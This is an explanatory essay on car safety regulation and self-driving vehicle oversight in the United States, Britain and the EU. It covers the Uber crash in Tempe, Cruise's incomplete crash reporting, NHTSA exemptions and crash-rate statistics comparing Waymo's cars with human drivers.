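The government has also tried informing buyers about crash safety. Since 1979 NHTSA has published the results of crashing new cars into a barrier at 35 mph, 5 mph faster than the standard then required. It introduced star ratings in the 1990s, and they have appeared on new cars' window stickers since 2007. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, added a tougher test in 1995, in which only part of the car's front hits the barrier. The institute reports that drivers of cars rated "good" in that test are 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated "poor".

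Car buyers pay for safety they can see. Mark Dreyfus and Kip Viscusi (1995) compared the prices of new and used cars with their death rates and other features. The extra amount people paid for safer models implied a value of $2.6 million to $3.7 million per statistical life, close to the $2.5 million the Department of Transportation was using in 1993. Fred Mannering and Clifford Winston argued the same year that demand for airbags had grown as drivers learned about them, and that the market was now supplying them efficiently. This is much better evidence for the self-interest argument than airline bookings after a crash, because buyers can compare cars before anyone gets hurt.

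However, ratings improve only what they measure. In 2012 the institute began testing crashes that hit only the driver's-side front corner, and only three of the first 11 luxury cars tested did acceptably well. Carmakers strengthened that corner, but when the institute ran the test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, only one earned a good rating. A binding standard can have the same flaw, as the airbag test did, but ratings are easier to change.

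Airlines would be harder to rate for safety than cars. An engineer can crash-test one car and expect others of the same model to behave similarly, but an airline's safety depends on maintenance and crew decisions that change from day to day.

### Do protected drivers take more risks?

The economist Sam Peltzman raised the best-known objection to car safety rules in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). A driver who expects to survive a crash has less reason to avoid one, and may therefore drive faster or less attentively. Economists call this the Peltzman effect. In simple terms,

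occupant deaths = crashes × chance of death in a crash

If a device cuts an occupant's chance of dying in a crash by 20% and drivers then crash 5% more often, occupant deaths fall by 16% (0.80 × 1.05 = 0.84), but pedestrians face 5% more crashes without any extra protection. Crashes would have to rise by 25% to cancel the benefit to occupants.

Peltzman fitted an equation to road deaths from 1947 to 1965, using factors such as income, alcohol consumption and the share of young drivers, and used it to project deaths to 1972. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without the new safety equipment, but the actual total was about what he projected without it. Fewer occupants died than projected, but more pedestrians died and there were more nonfatal crashes. He concluded that riskier driving offset virtually all of the benefit. A comparison between states did not show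 the same shift from occupants to pedestrians.

Leon Robertson replied in 1977 that Peltzman had mixed cars with motorcycles and trucks, which the new standards did not cover. A 1984 study by Robert Crandall and John Graham found some riskier driving, but far too little to offset the lives saved. The finding is notable because Crandall, writing with Winston, later argued that federal safety agencies achieve little. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) found that laws requiring seat belt use reduced deaths overall and did not significantly increase deaths among people outside the car.

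Studies of airbags and antilock brakes give Peltzman more support. Steven Peterson, George Hoffer and Edward Millner (1995) found that insurance claims rose after models gained airbags. Winston, Vikram Maheshri and Mannering (2006) followed drivers in Washington State and found that neither device significantly reduced their chance of a collision or injury, apparently because the drivers responded to the extra safety by traveling faster. Drivers may adapt more to better brakes, which they can feel working every day, than to a steering column they never think about. Together, the studies make a partial offset plausible for some equipment, but not the complete offset that Peltzman reported.

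Train crews may also have come to rely too much on automatic braking. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Safety Advisory 2026-01; Restricted Speed* (2026) describes seven collisions since 2024 on stretches where crews had to go slowly enough to stop within half the distance they could see. Positive train control, the automatic braking system, enforces an upper speed limit there but usually cannot detect a stopped train ahead. The agency lists excessive reliance on the system among the frequent causes. The advisory does not show that collisions became more common overall. Better training could address the problem without removing the automatic brakes.

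### When a mandate is worth its cost

Good information can achieve much of what a mandate would when buyers benefit from a product's safety themselves and can compare it with others. It protects people outside the transaction much less. A car buyer has little reason to pay for a hood that injures pedestrians less severely, and families living beside a railroad do not choose how it moves chlorine. Mandates also help when equipment works only if competitors install it too, as with trains that share track.

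Lawsuits could protect outsiders, but the law often limits such suits. Congress capped total damages from a passenger rail accident at $200 million in 1997, and the Chatsworth victims had to share that sum. A mandate can even weaken liability. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court barred a driver from suing over a car's lack of an airbag, because regulators had deliberately given manufacturers a choice in the 1984 rule.

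A mandate is still not worthwhile if the equipment costs too much for the harm it prevents. Positive train control solved a coordination problem, but spending even part of the $15 billion on road crossings, where far more people die, would probably have saved more lives. Congress ordered one expensive technology and set a deadline before anyone had compared it with the alternatives. It could have started with the lines that carried the most passengers and toxic gas, and extended the requirement only where the expected benefits justified it.

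Airbags were worth requiring despite the early deaths, but regulators should have tested them with child-sized dummies before making them compulsory. Buyers who distrust a new device can usually wait for a better version. A mandate removes that choice, so regulators have a greater duty to find out whom the device might hurt.

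## How self-driving cars are regulated in the United States

The federal law behind seat belt and airbag requirements also covers self-driving cars, but no federal standard sets how well their software must drive. NHTSA, which sets the vehicle standards, lets companies put the cars on the road without prior approval and intervenes if they prove dangerous. Some states also require permits. Airlines, by contrast, need the FAA's approval before they can sell tickets.

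### Self-certification

The federal standards cover brakes, lights, airbags and other parts of a car. Under self-certification, the maker declares that its vehicles meet the standards and can then sell them. NHTSA later buys some of the cars and tests them.

The federal standards mostly assume a human driver, as the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) points out. They have not needed to cover driving skill, because the states test and license drivers. When software replaces the human, that check is lost unless a state replaces it. Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the US market for robotaxis (self-driving cars that carry paying passengers), has used cars with a steering wheel and pedals. Such cars can meet every federal standard, so Waymo did not need NHTSA's permission to run them without a driver.

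| | Airlines | Self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The FAA issues a type certificate first | The maker certifies its own vehicles |
| Skill of the pilot or driver | The FAA tests and licenses pilots | No federal test of the software |
| Company | Needs an FAA operating certificate | Needs a permit in some states |
| Power to stop operations | The FAA can ground an aircraft or airline | NHTSA can order a recall, and a state can suspend a permit |
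| Crashes | The NTSB investigates every accident | Companies report certain crashes to NHTSA, and the NTSB investigates a few |

### Recalls and crash reports

If a car has a dangerous defect, its maker must recall it and fix it for free, even if the car meets every standard. NHTSA can order a recall if the maker refuses. If the defect is in the software, the company can often update its whole fleet remotely within days, whereas airlines had nine years to refit their fuel tanks.

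But someone has to discover the defect first, usually on a public road. In 2026 Waymo recalled thousands of cars and suspended freeway driving after some drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Its cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. A driving test could have included both construction zones and school buses.

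Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Before that, the agency learned of them haphazardly, from news stories, local police or the companies themselves. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) counts 517 reported crashes of self-driving cars between June and December 2025, and another 787 involving driver-assistance systems, which a human must supervise. The order does not require companies to report how many miles their cars drove, so these totals do not give accident rates. Between June 2025 and July 2026, NHTSA's contacts with companies over the reports contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

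### State permits

States license drivers, register cars and enforce traffic laws. California requires one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for offering the cars to the public. The state's Public Utilities Commission must also approve passenger services. Other states have required much less.

States set their own rules for testing self-driving cars, which lets a company choose its regulator. In December 2016, Uber began giving rides in self-driving test cars in San Francisco and refused to apply for a California permit. The state revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber moved them to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them. An airline cannot do this, because FAA rules apply in every state.

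### Tempe, 2018: the braking Uber switched off

On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if the system made a mistake.

The NTSB found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 350 feet away. Hard braking would have stopped the car in about 90 feet. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded its record of her earlier movements. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk.

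The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting, because false alarms could make the car brake hard unnecessarily. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond.

Volvo's emergency braking might have helped, but Uber disabled it whenever the experimental system was driving, so that the two systems would not interfere. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

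The only remaining safeguard was the safety driver, who was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber, which had cut the crew from two people to one several months earlier. Managers could review video of their drivers but rarely did. Uber's self-driving unit had no formal safety plan and no manager dedicated to safety.

NHTSA invited companies to submit voluntary safety assessments, and Arizona did not ask for a safety plan. The NTSB criticized Arizona's weak oversight and recommended that NHTSA make the assessments compulsory and evaluate them. In 2026, NHTSA was still preparing voluntary guidance to replace its 2017 version.

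Uber had good reason to avoid a fatal crash. After Herzberg's death, it stopped testing for nine months and settled with members of her family. In 2020 it transferred its self-driving unit to a competitor, Aurora, and invested $400 million in Aurora, although the crash was only one of the unit's problems. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

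After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car, turned on Volvo's braking system and removed the one-second delay. These precautions cost little, and if self-interest worked as its supporters expect, a company with so much to lose should have taken them earlier. Uber had nobody whose job was to assess the danger, and it does not seem to have knowingly accepted the risk. A required safety plan might have given someone that job.

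### San Francisco, 2023: what Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. It stopped, but its system wrongly registered a side collision, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

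The first impact was largely the fault of the human driver, who fled. The dragging was a failure of Cruise's software. Employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, but Cruise's early reports to NHTSA left it out. In meetings with officials, Cruise staff played a video of the whole event but did not mention the dragging, and in some meetings a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing it. Journalists saw a clip that ended before the car moved off again.

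Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that the staff who met officials had set out to deceive them. Federal prosecutors later judged the written record more harshly, and Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

| Action | Date | Cost to Cruise |
|---|---|---|
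| California suspends its driverless permits | October 2023 | No driverless service in its main market |
| Cruise recalls 950 cars | November 2023 | A software update |
| California Public Utilities Commission penalty | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA consent order | September 2024 | $1.5 million |
| Agreement with federal prosecutors | November 2024 | $500,000 |

The fines total about $2.1 million, roughly 0.02% of the more than $10 billion General Motors had put into Cruise. Losing the California permits did much more harm. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless operations in every state, saying it needed to rebuild public trust. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff in December. A year later, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the crash was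 probably not the only cause.

Cruise's punishment started with a regulator. Supporters of the self-interest argument can fairly point out that the company lost far more than any court or agency took from it, and that it halted its cars in states that had not ordered it to. But customers and investors cannot react to a danger that a company hides from them, and a company afraid of losing their trust has a motive to hide it. Federal reporting rules made Cruise's omission punishable, and California's permit system let the state act within weeks of learning the facts.

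### The Zoox exemption

Unlike Waymo's cars, cars without a steering wheel or pedals cannot meet standards written for a human driver. Zoox, owned by Amazon, builds such a vehicle and self-certified in 2022 that it met the standards. NHTSA investigated whether it did. According to Just Auto, the agency ended the inquiry in 2025 by granting an exemption and requiring Zoox to remove or cover any claim that the vehicle met all the standards.

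That first exemption from NHTSA let Zoox demonstrate its vehicles but not charge fares. The agency grants this kind of exemption for purposes such as research and display. A manufacturer that wants to sell its vehicles or run a business with them needs a different exemption. To grant it, NHTSA must take public comment and find that the vehicle fits one of four legal grounds.

On July 30, 2026, NHTSA announced the first commercial exemption for a purpose-built robotaxi. The exemption lets Zoox deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. NHTSA (2026) excused the vehicle from parts of eight standards, covering wipers, defrosters, lights, rear visibility, brakes, window glass and two kinds of occupant protection. The agency granted the exemption on the legal ground that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard.

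That comparison is mostly about hardware. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said in an interview that Zoox's systems exceeded the equivalent requirements, but "we still want to make sure" the driving system works properly (Aletihad, 2026). The agency therefore requires Zoox to report crashes and inappropriate stops on the road, and to operate within limits that NHTSA may widen or tighten as the technology changes. Morrison said the agency could withdraw the exemption over major safety problems. Zoox also had to satisfy regulators in Nevada and California before it could charge for rides there, Smart Cities Dive reported.

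Zoox needs NHTSA's permission only because its vehicles lack equipment such as a brake pedal. NHTSA therefore now has a power over Zoox close to the FAA's power over an airline's certificate. A company using the same driving software in an ordinary car would not need this federal permission.

### Removing the brake pedal

NHTSA is rewriting the standards so that fewer companies will need exemptions. In June 2026 it proposed to stop requiring a brake pedal in vehicles that no human can drive. According to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the vehicle would still have to stop within the same distance, measured from the moment its computer sends the braking command, and its parking brake would still have to hold it on a 20% slope for five minutes. A warning light for brake faults would have to be visible from every seat, since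 there is no driver to see it.

These changes are sensible, because a pedal that nobody should use doesn't make the car safer and a passenger might press it by mistake. The agency has proposed similar changes for wipers, defrosters, the gear display and the tire information label, and is considering others for mirrors and lights.

Federal oversight of vehicles like Zoox's will weaken if the rule changes take effect before NHTSA has a standard for driving. Once the changes are complete, "individual vehicle exemptions may no longer be necessary", according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*. Without exemptions, the agency would lose the special control over how these vehicles operate that it gets from the conditions attached to them. The agency could avoid this by finishing the driving standard first, or by applying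 Zoox's reporting conditions to every robotaxi company.

Tesla could benefit soon if regulators allow driverless cars without steering wheels. By July 2026 it had begun producing the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, according to Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026). NHTSA opened an investigation of the Cybercab in September. Under type certification, a regulator would have settled its questions about the design before the vehicle carried passengers.

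### A driving test for software

NHTSA announced in March 2026 that it would develop performance requirements for automated driving. The government's list of planned rules, published in July, includes an advance notice on "Performance Assessments", according to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026). An advance notice only asks for ideas, and a proposed rule and a final rule would have to follow. NHTSA had already taken the first step almost six years earlier, when it issued an advance notice on the same subject, *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020).

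Morrison wants to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. NHTSA is paying $5 million for a three-year research partnership to help develop the standards, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. If the partnership runs the full three years from July 2026, it will end about six months after Morrison's deadline.

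Writing the test will be hard. The law requires federal vehicle standards to be objective, and Morrison says a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle passes. This is easy for brakes, because an engineer can measure stopping distance on a track, but driving involves countless situations. If NHTSA publishes a fixed list of situations, companies can train their software to handle that list. Carmakers did something similar when they strengthened only the corner that crash testers hit. NHTSA could reduce the problem by publishing the rules for generating situations and then choosing the test situations at random. NHTSA (2026) told Congress that it was studying simulation, tests that mix virtual objects with real ones, and independent recorders that check what a car's sensors detected on the road.

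An earlier plan would have relied more on the companies. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary program in which companies would share more safety information and submit to independent assessment in return for an easier route to exemptions. It withdrew the plan in June 2026 because few companies seemed likely to join. Carmakers' representatives had said the reporting burden would outweigh the benefits, while the National Safety Council had wanted the program to be compulsory.

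Voluntary reporting worked much better in aviation, partly because pilots who reported mistakes gained protection from FAA penalties. Companies running ordinary cars with automated driving had little to gain from AV STEP, since they could already operate without federal approval.

### Blocking ambulances and fire engines

On July 8, 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to the developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency rejected the excuse that such scenes are rare, and told the companies to present solutions at meetings by the end of the month.

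This problem supports the argument for regulation. A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine may delay its passenger by a few minutes, while the person waiting for the fire engine could die. That person is not the company's customer and may never learn why help came late, so the company is unlikely to lose money through lost business or a lawsuit. Bad publicity puts some pressure on companies, and Zoox recalled its software over how it handled heavy smoke, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*.

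The letter set no standard and no specific penalty. A bill introduced by Representative Kevin Mullin would supply both. Fischer (2026), in *Green Lights and Red Flags*, describes its main requirements:

- Companies would have to run an emergency hotline around the clock and answer within 30 seconds.
- Officials could order cars to avoid an area for up to 72 hours, and companies would have two minutes to comply.
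- NHTSA would have two years to set minimum standards for how the cars behave around emergency crews.

### The national strategy and Congress

The Department of Transportation published a national strategy for automated vehicles on September 3, 2026. According to *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026), the strategy creates no binding obligations and keeps the division of authority between NHTSA and the states. When a self-driving car breaks a traffic law, the violation may also be evidence of a safety defect (Fischer, 2026). A state's traffic records could therefore help NHTSA decide when to order a recall.

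In July, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress for higher limits on exemptions, standards written for driverless vehicles, and a voluntary pilot program that would override state laws. He also asked for mandatory safety management systems like those the FAA requires of airlines. That requirement would address Uber's main failing in Tempe. Overriding state laws before a federal driving standard exists would be riskier, because California's permit was the strongest control anyone had over Cruise.

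In January 2026, House members circulated a draft of the SELF DRIVE Act, which would add a section on standards for automated driving to the federal vehicle safety law. By July, a House committee had also advanced a transportation bill with rules for self-driving trucks. But in June, Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) described the path to a comprehensive law as still uncertain.

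Jeff Farrah, head of the industry's trade association, wrote in *Securing American Leadership in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) that "the AV industry needs federal action". Aviation companies made a similar appeal before the Air Commerce Act of 1926. Robotaxi companies may hope that a federal standard would reassure passengers, but they would also gain if a looser national standard replaced strict state rules.

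### Approval before use in Britain and Europe

*Governing autonomous vehicles* (Taeihagh and Lim, 2018) found that most governments were then avoiding strict rules for self-driving cars. Britain's code of practice for testing them had no legal force, but Britain has since chosen a system much closer to the one for airlines.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorize a vehicle as self-driving before anyone can use it as one. The safety principles used in that decision must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver. A company must take legal responsibility for how each authorized vehicle drives, and services with no human in charge also need a licensed operator. Independent inspectors can investigate incidents without assigning blame, as the NTSB does.

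The Act makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information about a vehicle or give false information about its safety, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. It would therefore cover the kind of omission Cruise made. Most of this system is not yet operating. The government plans to bring it fully into force in the second half of 2027, and created a separate permit scheme so that pilot passenger services could start from spring 2026.

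The European Union has required type approval for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The maker must show a national authority how it manages safety, explain why the vehicle is safe, and put it through tests. The 2022 rules limited approvals to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year, and member states still decide where the vehicles may operate.

Approval does not guarantee safety. Authorities in both Europe and the United States approved Volkswagen diesel cars whose software recognized an official emissions test and cut pollution only during it. A self-driving system could also perform better in a test than on the street, even if nobody intended to cheat, so regulators need to keep checking it after approval.

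Countries are starting to agree on what self-driving car companies should have to prove. On June 24, 2026, the United States, China, Japan and European countries voted for global rules on automated driving. The draft that NHTSA sought comment on required a safety management system, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring after it goes into service. American regulators may find it hard to turn these requirements into a federal standard, because judging a company's safety argument takes discretion and US vehicle law requires objective tests.

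By the summer of 2026, American companies were selling hundreds of thousands of robotaxi rides a week, more than a year before Britain expects its full approval system to be ready. Whether a delay like Britain's prevents or causes deaths depends on how safely the cars drive compared with people.

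## Does the aviation argument apply to self-driving cars?

Most premises of the regulation argument hold for robotaxi companies at least as well as for airlines. But self-driving cars crash often enough for researchers to measure their safety within months, and companies can change their software overnight. Also, the usual alternative to a robotaxi is a car driven by a human, and around 40,000 people die on US roads each year.

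### What passengers can know

Passengers can't inspect a robotaxi's software, just as they can't inspect an airliner's engine, and they learn very little about its safety from a smooth ride. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about one every 265,000 miles. At that rate, someone who rode ten miles a day would go about 73 years between injury crashes, on average.

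Robotaxi passengers could learn much more from crash statistics than airline passengers can. Airline crashes are too rare to rank the major US airlines, but robotaxi fleets have enough crashes for a meaningful comparison. If companies published comparable rates, a careful company could charge more or attract more riders, as carmakers do when their crash ratings are good. Only Waymo publishes the mileage needed for this comparison, so for now passengers know almost as little as the argument for regulation assumes. Most of the published record also comes from older software than the version passengers ride with.

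### People who never chose the ride

An airliner mostly endangers the people who bought tickets, but a robotaxi also endangers pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars. They did not choose the company and cannot punish it by taking their business elsewhere. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless cars in reported crashes had no passenger aboard, so everyone at risk in those crashes was outside the robotaxi.

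Lawsuits may protect these people better than they protect victims of ordinary drivers. Alphabet, Amazon and Tesla can pay large damages, while many drivers carry little insurance. But a start-up running out of money is more like the nearly bankrupt airline in the economic model. So the premise that companies escape part of the cost of a crash is weaker for the current leaders than for companies trying to catch up.

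### The race for market share

An airline that skimps on safety mostly saves money, but a robotaxi company that does so can also save time. A few more months of testing may let a rival establish itself in a city first. Uber's decision to put one person in its test cars instead of two shows how easily a company can give up a cheap precaution.

Waymo, the leader, has less reason to hurry than its rivals because it has more business to lose from a bad crash. Even so, in July 2026 it was already serving the public in more than ten cities and preparing to run cars without drivers in four more. Even if a company is careful, fast growth means that any mistake reaches more streets before anyone notices it.

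### One fault in every car

A tired pilot endangers one aircraft, but a fault in shared software can cause the same mistake in every car. MCAS was dangerous for this reason too. A fix can also reach every car at once, whereas human drivers each have to learn from their own mistakes.

Waymo's trouble with school buses shows that a quick fix may not work. Its software could make a car stop for a bus with flashing red lights and then drive past. Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating all the affected cars on November 17, 2025. A year later NHTSA began reviewing whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified came after it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents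 It Counted Came After the* (2026).

Crash statistics would probably not have revealed this problem, because a car can pass school buses many times before a child is in the way.

### How many miles it takes

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a certain kind of crash. If its true rate is r crashes per mile, the chance of such a clean record is about e^(−rn). The highest rate that still gives at least a 5% chance satisfies

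e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives an upper bound on the true rate with 95% confidence. To show that its rate is below a human rate h, a fleet with no crashes must therefore drive 3/h miles. Waymo's cars drove over 4 million miles a week in early 2026, and the table uses that pace.

| Outcome | Human rate | Clean miles needed | Time at 4 million miles a week |
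|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 per million miles | 0.8 million | Less than two days |
| Crash with serious injury or death | 0.21 per million miles | 14 million | Less than four weeks |
| Death | 1.2 per 100 million miles | 250 million | 14 months |

The first two human rates are Waymo's estimates for its own cities, and the third is the national death rate for 2024. A fleet that has some crashes needs more miles than one that has none, but a large fleet can still provide a lot of evidence quickly. At its usual rate, Waymo would expect about three injury crashes a week. If a bad update made its cars as dangerous as human drivers, Waymo would expect 15 a week.

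Airlines cannot learn this way. They had one fatal accident per 16.3 million flight hours from 2001 to 2017, so a new jet would have to fly 49 million hours without one to show that it was safer. A fleet of 1,000 jets, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 16 years to do that. The FAA therefore has to judge an airliner mainly from its design and tests, whereas a car regulator can also use early results on the road.

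### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Waymo's peer-reviewed study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. It compares Waymo's rates for 11 types of crash with those of human drivers, calculated from police reports and traffic data. Waymo reports that its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

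The company has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles in five areas, through June 2026:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row works out to about three crashes for Waymo, where human drivers would have had 58. That difference is too large to be due to chance. The more serious doubt is whether the comparison is fair, because Waymo has to estimate the human figures.

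Waymo adjusts the human injury rate to include crashes that nobody reports to the police, which it puts at 32% of all injury crashes. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be 2.56 per million miles and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. Waymo also gives more weight to crash rates in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Its injury rate is similar in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles. But its estimate for human drivers is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so its reported advantage is 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix.

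The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies filed with NHTSA and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, 68% lower than the rate for human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often. The lower rate of being rear-ended counts against the suspicion that the cars avoid at-fault crashes by braking abruptly.

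IIHS's results vary more by city than Waymo's. According to its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the cars had driven few miles. IIHS counted many crashes without injuries, which partly explains why its overall figure is less favorable than Waymo's. For injury crashes, it found an 81% reduction, close to Waymo's figure.

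Insurance claims point in the same direction. In 2024 Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues, from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, compared claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with those of human drivers. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. The gap was almost as large compared with drivers of the newest cars, so modern brakes and other equipment do not explain it. Waymo had only two injury claims, but even the upper bound for that count, 6.3, is well below the 26 expected of human drivers over the same distance.

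Some of Waymo's advantage comes from empty cars, which have nobody inside to injure. Jang found an injury in 28% of the more serious crashes with driverless cars, compared with 66% of those with human drivers. When only driverless cars with passengers were counted, the figure was 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. They can't explain all of the benefit, because crashes in which an airbag deployed also fell, by 82%, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard.

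These comparisons use all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver is harder to meet, and nobody has the mileage data to calculate a separate crash rate for such drivers. The results also leave out freeways and snow. They are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the city streets where they operate, but not that they would everywhere.

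### Tesla and the companies that publish no mileage

Waymo's results are not evidence about any other company's software. Tesla said in July 2026 that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Even if that means no injury crashes, the rule of three shows only that the true injury-crash rate is probably below 7.9 per million miles, a limit more than twice the human rate in Waymo's cities.

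Tesla's Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). The record may be less bad than that count suggests. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four of the crashes happened at about 5 mph or less while the cars were operating without a driver, and that the two with injuries happened in faster tests with a driver aboard. Without the mileage, nobody outside Tesla can tell whether eight crashes is a high number.

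*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) covers deaths involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems. A human must supervise those systems, so the crashes do not measure the safety of Tesla's robotaxis. But parts of the federal records are blacked out, which makes it harder for outsiders to learn from them.

Jang compared the kinds of crashes that cars have, which made it possible to study every company without knowing its mileage. In rear-end collisions serious enough to include, driverless cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them. Among human drivers, the two are equally common. Without the largest operator, the ratio was about one to seven, though the small sample makes that figure very uncertain. This suggests that the other companies' cars also rarely run into the vehicle ahead, but a company's cars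 could have a reassuring mix of crashes and still crash too often.

### Has anyone shown a lower death rate?

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organization RAND calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were safer than human drivers. By their estimate, a fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's cars now cover it in about 16 months.

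If Waymo kept driving 4 million miles a week after June, it had driven about 360 million miles in its five main areas by early December 2026. That would be enough if there had been no deaths, but people have died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. In August 2026 a man died in Dallas after a car hit him and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Neither account suggests that Waymo's car caused the death, but both deaths count in a comparison that ignores fault.

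Each death raises the upper bound:

| Deaths counted | Upper bound after 360 million miles, per 100 million | Miles needed to get below 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 250 million |
| 1 | 1.3 | 395 million |
| 2 | 1.7 | 525 million |
| 3 | 2.2 | 646 million |

With two deaths, Waymo would need about 525 million miles, which it could reach in the second half of 2027 if no more people died. The comparison is also rough. The national rate includes rural roads, which are deadlier than city streets, and this makes Waymo look safer. But the national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles crashed, while this count attributes to Waymo every death in a crash that involved one of its cars. Waymo says it has not driven enough to show a statistically significant difference in deaths.

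Waymo's cars have 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, so they have probably reduced deaths, but nobody has shown this directly. There is far too little public evidence to tell whether any other company's cars have.

### What delay could cost

In 2017 Kalra and David Groves, also at RAND, modeled what would happen if the country allowed self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In nearly all their scenarios, allowing the cars earlier saved more lives, and over decades the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives. Slightly safer cars would save some lives immediately, and the miles they drove would help companies improve them.

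The model assumes that regulators can tell when a car is 10% safer than a human driver. They cannot learn this from death counts, because confirming so small an improvement would take about 220 deaths and 20 billion miles, or nearly a century at Waymo's present pace. They could confirm it from injury crashes in about 65 million miles. The model also does not justify allowing a car that may be more dangerous than a human driver, so a new company would still have to provide some evidence first.

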